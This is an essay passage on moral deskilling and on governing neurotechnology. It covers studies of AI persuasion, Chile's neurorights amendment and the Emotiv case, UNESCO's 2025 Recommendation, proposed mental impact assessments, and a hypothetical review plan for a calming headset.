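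The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure based on how widely people's views differ, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36, roughly ten times as far. The team concluded that a company would have to sway its users openly, where regulators and customers could object. They had chosen basic income because few people have firm views on it, so a covert chatbot would probably do no better on abortion.

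Neither figure measures a moral capacity. The larger shift could have come from people sensibly weighing a good argument. The small covert effect is not evidence against deskilling either, because both groups used a chatbot for twelve weeks. If that had made everyone slightly worse at thinking for themselves, comparing the groups would not have revealed it.

People's ability to correct a mistake is one sign that a capacity has survived. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy. But a later correction reversed the false beliefs, so these people could still respond to evidence.

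### What a study of moral deskilling would have to measure

A medical study is a useful model for testing whether people lose moral skill when they rely on AI, because the researchers measured doctors' skill without AI both before and after their clinics introduced it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and his colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one suspicious growth in about 28 per cent of patients before the change and about 22 per cent afterwards. The researchers had not assigned doctors at random, so something else may have caused part of the decline.

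A study of moral skill would need the same features and some others.

- **A test beforehand.** *AI as Teammate* (2026) describes deskilling as the most visible kind of harm to learners, because a person's later performance falls below what she has already shown she can do. Trainees who never acquire a skill have no such earlier score, so researchers would have to compare them with trainees who learnt without AI.
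- **Random assignment.** Some people would go on making the decisions, others would decide with advice, and others would only approve a machine's choices, for at least several months.
- **A later test without AI, on new cases.** Some of the cases should come from outside work, to show how far any loss had spread.
- **Separate measures of skill, concern and opinion.** A manager may turn away more patients because she misreads their files, because she cares less, or because someone has persuaded her that hospitals must save money.
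- **A period of renewed practice.** If the skill came back within a few weeks, the loss would matter much less.

Measuring the skill is the hardest part, because researchers can check a diagnosis by examining a growth under a microscope but have no comparable test for a moral judgement. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025), which reports three small pilot studies of exercises for people who supervise AI, holds that moral decisions can hardly be sorted into correct and incorrect, but that a good process for reaching them can be described. Researchers could therefore test what people notice. They might write files that each contain ten facts bearing on a patient's welfare, such as that he lives alone and cannot manage stairs. Suppose both groups of managers mentioned eight of the ten at the start. If, after a year, those using the program mentioned six and the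 others still mentioned eight, that would be good evidence of deskilling.

No study of this kind seems to exist. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that the literature on moral deskilling consists mostly of conceptual work and narrative reviews, and mentions one classroom quasi-experiment. Humanising Machine Intelligence said in its plan that AI was too new and powerful for anyone to wait for a long study, and proposed short experiments instead. MINT's page on the project's $234,000 grant, *Templeton World Charity Foundation*, mentions a philosophy paper as a result but no experiment.

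The long study would be more informative, and postponing it makes it harder to do. Researchers need baseline scores from people who have made such decisions without AI, and they need some of those people to help decide which facts in a file matter. If hospitals adopt these programs widely, fewer such people will be available each year.

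## Writing norms for neurotechnology and design that can be revised, 2017 to 2026

Studies of moral skill take years, and companies can sell devices that act on the brain in the meantime. Legislators and designers therefore have to work with the standards they have now, knowing that the devices may change those standards. They can try to make a few protections permanent, or make rules and devices easy to revise. Most proposals since 2017 do some of both.

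### Rights over one's own mind

Ienca and Andorno (2017), in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, proposed four rights:

- **Cognitive liberty:** people may refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology.
- **Mental privacy:** nobody may collect or share information from a person's brain without authority, including information she does not consciously control.
- **Mental integrity:** nobody may harm a person by altering her brain activity without her consent.
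- **Psychological continuity:** nobody may alter a person's personality or sense of identity without her consent, even if the change does her no harm.

Their model was genetics, where international declarations of 1997 and 2003 had adapted older rights to genetic testing and recognised a new one, the right not to know one's own genetic information.

Under their test, an action threatens mental integrity if it manipulates neural signals directly, lacks the person's informed consent, and causes physical or psychological harm. A hacker who broke into a patient's brain implant and damaged tissue would meet all three conditions. The company that sells the hospital manager her headset meets only the first, because she agreed to wear it and the people it harms are her patients. Psychological continuity does not cover this case either, because it also concerns changes made without consent.

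Cognitive liberty might even count in the headset's favour. The German legal scholar Christoph Bublitz defined it in 2013 as a right both to alter one's own mental states with such tools and to refuse them, but Ienca and Andorno adopted only the right to refuse. Some philosophers would say that a device violates mental integrity only if it bypasses a person's reasoning and leaves her alienated from her own mental states. The headset would not meet that definition, because it leaves the manager content with her new attitudes. These rights would protect her if the hospital ordered her to wear it, but not if she chose to.

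There is still a good argument for fixing rights of this kind while leaving other norms open.

1. Many norms will change, and some of them should.
2. People can tell good changes from bad ones only if they can think, object and listen to objections.
3. Anyone who could alter their brains without consent could remove those abilities, and the objections would go too.
4. Lawmakers should therefore make the protection of those abilities much harder to revise than other rules.

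The legal writer Wrye Sententia made a similar point when she called control over one's own consciousness "the necessary substrate for just about every other freedom". Unlike the arguments of Jonas and Habermas, this one does not depend on a theory of human nature. It also avoids the main fault of the God Machine, which would have kept a mistaken ban in place forever. If people can still think and object, they can discover that a ban was a mistake.

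But people have to interpret a fixed right, and their standards can change. When Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis described privacy in 1890 as a right "to be let alone", they were mostly worried about newspaper gossip. Lawyers later extended the right to personal data. That was useful, but judges who had grown used to brain recording could also reinterpret the right to narrow it. Exceptions can widen too. Ienca and Andorno do not treat mental privacy or mental integrity as absolute, and they leave it to public debate whether the state might ever force treatment on persistent violent offenders. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe instead proposed making the skull "a domain of absolute privacy", even against a court order. His rule would be harder to weaken, but it would forbid a scan that might prevent a bombing.

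### Whether new rights are needed

Bublitz (2022), in *Novel Neurorights*, attacked a different list, five rights that the Neurorights Initiative had been promoting to governments. They included a right to free will and a right to equal access to mental augmentation. The campaigners argued that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights contained nothing to deal with neurotechnology because its drafters could hardly have imagined it in 1948. Bublitz replied that human rights are abstract so that they can cover cases nobody foresaw, and that lawyers treat many treaties as "living documents". He also feared that a long list of new rights would devalue the old ones. Rights limit what a democratic majority can decide, and a strict right to mental privacy could obstruct useful research or the gathering of evidence against criminals.

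The charge of vagueness is easy to support. The campaigners' right to free will would give people "ultimate control over their own decision making", without unknown manipulation by neurotechnology. If the company tells the manager exactly what the headset does, she knows about the manipulation. A court would then have to decide whether a device that makes her choices easier gives her more or less control over them.

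Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel have raised two objections to a right to mental integrity: familiar rights already provide the protection it would offer, and people are not generally obliged to avoid influencing each other's minds. Aas's *In defence of mental integrity* addresses both. The second has a fairly simple answer, at least for brain stimulation. A friend who argues with the manager also influences her, but she can answer the friend's arguments, which she cannot do with an electric current.

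The charge of redundancy is stronger, but it does little to weaken the case for fixed protection. If existing rights to privacy, health and integrity already cover brain devices, lawmakers have a fixed standard and need only apply it. Even writers who find the four-part list useful need not treat it as final, and *Neurorights*, which compares reforms in the global south with the Brazilian case, warns against doing so.

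### Chile's amendment and the Emotiv case

Chile was the first country to put such rights in its constitution. An amendment of October 2021 requires the law to provide "special safeguards for cerebral activity as well as the information deriving from it", as translated by Ruiz, Valera and colleagues (2024) in *Neurorights in the Constitution*. They took part in the discussions before the amendment, where some people objected that the constitution already protected privacy. They suspect that the politics of the time helped the amendment pass. After mass protests in 2019, Chileans were preparing to rewrite the constitution, and some politicians wanted it to contain every possible right.

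Guido Girardi, a former senator who had helped initiate the amendment, brought the first important case. He had bought an Insight, a headset that records the brain's electrical activity, from the American company Emotiv. According to SCJN's *Rol N° 105.065-2023 GIRARDI/EMOTIV INC* (2025), a summary from Mexico's Supreme Court, he could not export his brain data because he used the free licence. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court held that Emotiv had violated his mental integrity and privacy by storing the data, and ordered the company to delete it.

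Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* reports that the public health authority then decided, in 2024, that the Insight was not a medical device because Emotiv did not sell it for diagnosis or treatment. The Insight therefore fell outside the authority's ordinary control. A bill to implement the amendment had passed the Senate but was still before the Chamber of Deputies in April 2026. Some commentators think ordinary privacy law could have supported much of the ruling.

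The case concerned a device that reads the brain, so it gives little guidance on one that changes its user's judgement. The remedy also suited the wrong because a company can delete a recording, whereas no court could order the company to restore the manager's concern if the loss proved permanent.

The bill comes closer to addressing the manager's problem. As Ruiz and colleagues describe it, the health authority could restrict or prohibit uses meant to influence people's conduct without their consent. Producers and importers of commercial devices would have to compensate consumers for damage even if they had not been careless. But the manager consents, and her patients are not the company's consumers. Ruiz and colleagues worry instead that overprotective laws will hold back medical research, as they say another recent Chilean law already has.

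### The UNESCO Recommendation

In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. UN News (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance on which governments can base national policies, with an emphasis on dignity, rights and freedoms, including freedom of thought. In a summary published in January 2026, the Canadian, German and British national commissions for UNESCO write that the Recommendation "prohibits any implicit and explicit coercion to use neurotechnology", although it can only urge governments to prohibit such coercion.

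Under the provisions on work, which are the most relevant to the manager, employers should introduce neurotechnology only after consulting workers and deciding jointly with them. Each worker should opt in individually and be able to opt out at any time. A hospital that followed this advice could not make the headset a condition of her job. However, the summary mentions no role in the decision for people outside the workplace whom the device affects, such as her patients. It also calls for an oversight mechanism for schools to address risks such as "dependency or de-skilling", which could include the loss of moral skill.

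UNESCO officials wanted the text to last. Slides from a talk by UNESCO's Dafna Feinholz, published by the French medical research institute Inserm (2026), describe the framework as "agile, dynamic and adaptable". The national commissions' summary gives no date for a review and names nobody to carry one out, so governments would have to build reviews into their own rules. They may need those reviews most for the use of neurotechnology to enhance healthy people. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* (Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the negotiators had to leave their disagreement about such enhancement unresolved.

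### Testing for effects on the mind

Bublitz and colleagues want companies to put every non-medical brain implant through a "mental impact assessment" before they sell it. Researchers would look for adverse effects on users' minds under realistic conditions, including subtle effects on thought and emotion. They would examine mental functioning and patterns of behaviour, and interview users at length about how the device changes their experience. Bublitz and colleagues do not settle who would run the assessment, but they want academics, clinicians, regulators and companies to develop it together, and suggest public funding so that the cost does not drive out small firms.

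They insist on testing before sale because restrictions become very hard to impose once people depend on a product, which is the Collingridge dilemma. They cite the smartphone as a warning. School boards in Ontario are suing social media companies over products they say were negligently designed for compulsive use, but such cases take years and begin only after the harm has occurred.

Testing a device before sale cannot reveal all its effects. If none of 300 volunteers suffers a particular effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, or 10,000 people among a million buyers. Bublitz and colleagues therefore also want devices monitored after sale, partly because some effects depend on how many other people use the device.

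Until the assessment works, they propose a moratorium on selling non-medical implants, and a ban on such implants for children. Although they do not mention it, a moratorium also keeps the practice from changing people's opinion of it before people decide whether to allow it, as the Dutch ban on creating embryos for research does. But it could keep a useful device off the market for years, since they admit that the assessment may take that long to develop. They also acknowledge that past moratoria have a mixed record.

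The moratorium would not cover the manager's headset. In 2022 the European Union put non-medical stimulators of this kind in its highest risk category for medical devices. Manufacturers must reduce psychological risks as far as possible, and Bublitz and colleagues think doing this properly requires a mental impact assessment. Neuroscientists protested because the rules also affected research devices. In the United States, non-medical stimulators fall only under general laws such as consumer protection law.

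An assessment could detect or miss a change in moral capacity, depending on what the researchers decide to measure. The results for the manager's headset might look like this.

| What researchers measure | Result after a year | Does it raise an alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep and distress | Better | No |
| Attention and memory | Unchanged | No |
| Her own account of her experience | Calm and satisfied | No |
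| Her choices when other people bear the harm | Less weight on harm | Yes |
| Her patients' accounts | More complaints | Yes |

Bublitz and colleagues' proposal is broad enough to include the last two rows, but it does not name moral capacities, and an assessment that concentrated on users' mental health would probably approve the headset. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, addresses moral capacities more explicitly, but for a different technology, the drone swarms that emergency services may use after disasters. He wants developers to ask how well a system performs and whether it sustains or erodes its operator's capacity for moral judgement. He also warns that a rule requiring human control can end up requiring only that the operator confirm a prompt on a screen, with no real chance to disagree.

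The word "adverse" is also a problem because people could reasonably disagree about whether some changes, such as citalopram's effect on the price of a shock, are improvements. Researchers would do better to report the size and direction of any such change and leave its evaluation to others. They should also report how the change varies between users. If the weight on harm fell from 3 to 2 in one user out of ten and stayed at 3 in the rest, the average would fall only to 2.9, and a summary that gave only averages might make the effect look negligible.

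### Design for values that may change

Engineers already try to design technologies around values such as privacy and safety. Van de Poel (2022) points out in *Understanding value change* that this becomes harder if the values change after the design is finished. He thinks designers should try to anticipate such changes, for instance with techno-moral scenarios, and also prepare for changes they cannot anticipate by monitoring a technology's consequences and making it flexible and adjustable.

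His account of values also shows why monitoring is difficult. He draws on the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's work on "pluralistic ignorance", in which people follow a norm they privately dislike because each believes the others approve of it. In several countries where female genital cutting is widespread, surveys find that far fewer people support it than practise it. Similarly, if 15 of a hospital's 20 managers disliked the headset but each thought she was the only one, all 20 might keep wearing it, and an observer would wrongly conclude that their values had changed unless she questioned them anonymously.

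The timing of a review also matters. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart held that people form their values mainly before adulthood, so a society's values change largely as one generation replaces another. Van de Poel cites him, but also cites studies finding that migration, education or technology can change adults' values. If Inglehart is mostly right, a review after five years that questioned only the first users would miss the larger effect on people who grew up with the device.

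De Jong (2025) observes in *Ethics Readiness of Technology* that flexible design still requires some foresight, because designers have to know what to make adjustable. Yet flexibility was supposed to address the difficulty of foreseeing a technology's effects. In practice, it often amounts to an evaluation every few years. Some dangers also come from what a technology is for. A large quantum computer that can break the codes protecting private messages is still dangerous even if its makers can adjust it.

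Changing standards add a further difficulty, because an adjustable device helps only if somebody wants to adjust it, and the managers who had come to give harm less weight did not want to. A company that can turn the current down with a software update can also turn it up. Designers could make the current easy to turn down and slow to turn up, or have the device stop after a set period unless the user decides again to use it, preferably after some weeks without it.

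Law can be flexible too. Vetter (2021), in *Changing Values, Changing Technologies*, reports on a Delft conference where Lonneke Poort and Sanne Taekema discussed European rules on genetically modified crops, which newer gene-editing methods had strained. They accepted that law can hardly keep up with technology, but argued that it can give people a way to discuss the values at stake. At the same conference, Marianne Boenink and Olya Kudina acknowledged that methods for studying value change do not settle which values people should hold, and that users of these methods risk favouring the values of their own time.

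### Matching the questions to the stage of development

De Jong proposes matching the ethical method to how far a technology has developed. Engineers rate this on a scale of technology readiness levels, and de Jong adds a parallel scale of "ethics readiness". Early on, when nobody knows what a device will do, people should examine how its promoters describe it, who shapes those descriptions, and who will have to live with the results. Once the device's effects become clearer, people can assess them. De Jong tries this approach on quantum technologies.

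Brain implants show why the early questions are worth asking. Bublitz and colleagues quote the aim of Elon Musk's company Neuralink "to unlock human potential", and say the company sees ordinary human limits as deficiencies for an implant to correct. A critic can question that view before anyone has sold an implant to a healthy person, and without predicting what the implant will do.

The scale is less helpful when a technology changes the people who judge it. De Jong's levels track how much people know about a technology, and knowledge usually grows with use. If use also changes people's standards, they will know the most about the device when their judgment is least independent of it. By the time the hospital's managers know exactly how many patients the headset harms, they may have come to call their own indifference "composure". So people should keep asking what a device's users call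 its effects, and why, long after it has reached the market.

### An illustration: a headset for staying calm

The following plan is an illustration that no regulator has adopted, and the numbers are invented unless a study is named. Suppose a company wants to sell a headset that passes a weak direct current through the scalp, and promises that it will keep people calm at work. Ienca and Andorno described portable stimulators of this general type as the most common kind sold to consumers in 2017. Experiments on brain stimulation so far give little reason to expect a large effect on moral choice, so tests of the headset might well find no effect.

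**What to measure before use.** Suppose researchers recruit 400 volunteers and give half of them a real headset and half a dummy. Each volunteer judges a set of concrete cases and makes the same kind of choices between money and shocks as in the citalopram experiment. They do this before first wearing the headset, after eight weeks of use, and a month after stopping. Both groups start at 44p for a shock to a stranger, the average on placebo in that experiment. After eight weeks, the price has fallen to 33p with the real headset but is still 44p with the dummy. If the price in the real-headset group is still 33p a month after they stop, the company should not sell the device as one whose effects end when people take it off.

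Users can report what the headset is like, but they should not decide alone whether its effects are acceptable. A panel could include people who have never worn it, former users who have had a long break, and people affected by users' decisions, such as patients or junior staff. The panel would read 100 decisions without knowing which ones users made while wearing the headset. It should also record its judgments for later panels. If the first panel objects to 30 of the decisions and a panel ten years later objects to only 12 of the same 100, standards have changed. The comparison cannot show which panel was right, but the later one would have to give its reasons. A new fact about the patients would be a better reason than having got used to such decisions.

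**What should trigger a review.** The company and the regulator agree on the triggers before sale, while neither has much experience of the device to bend its judgement:

- a fall of more than a tenth in the weight users give to harm to others, compared with the dummy group
- a rise in complaints from people affected by users' decisions
- any software update that changes the strength or placement of the current
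- a marked difference between an earlier and a later panel on the same cases
- the passing of two years, even if nobody has complained

A review should go ahead even if users are satisfied, because the headset may have caused their satisfaction. A single bad result should lead first to a repeat of the test, not straight to a ban. If researchers test ten independent measures on a device that does nothing, using the conventional 5 per cent threshold, they have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

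The company can stop the current, delete the data and refund the buyers, but it cannot reverse decisions people made while wearing the headset. Employers may also have come to expect unusually calm staff, and that expectation could outlast the product. A limited release would reduce these lasting effects. If only some departments used the headset for the first two years, staff in the others would still know how to work without it and could help judge the results.

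Someone will eventually want to change the triggers. The regulator could let a panel tighten them at once but loosen them only with the agreement of members who have not used the device. If such a rule had applied to morality in general, it would have helped to preserve the sexual norms of the Netherlands before the pill, including the law's failure to recognise rape within marriage. The rule should therefore cover only the tests of users' capacity to judge and the right of affected people to be heard. Even then, it might keep a harmless device off the market for too long, so the regulator should have to justify the rule again at each review.
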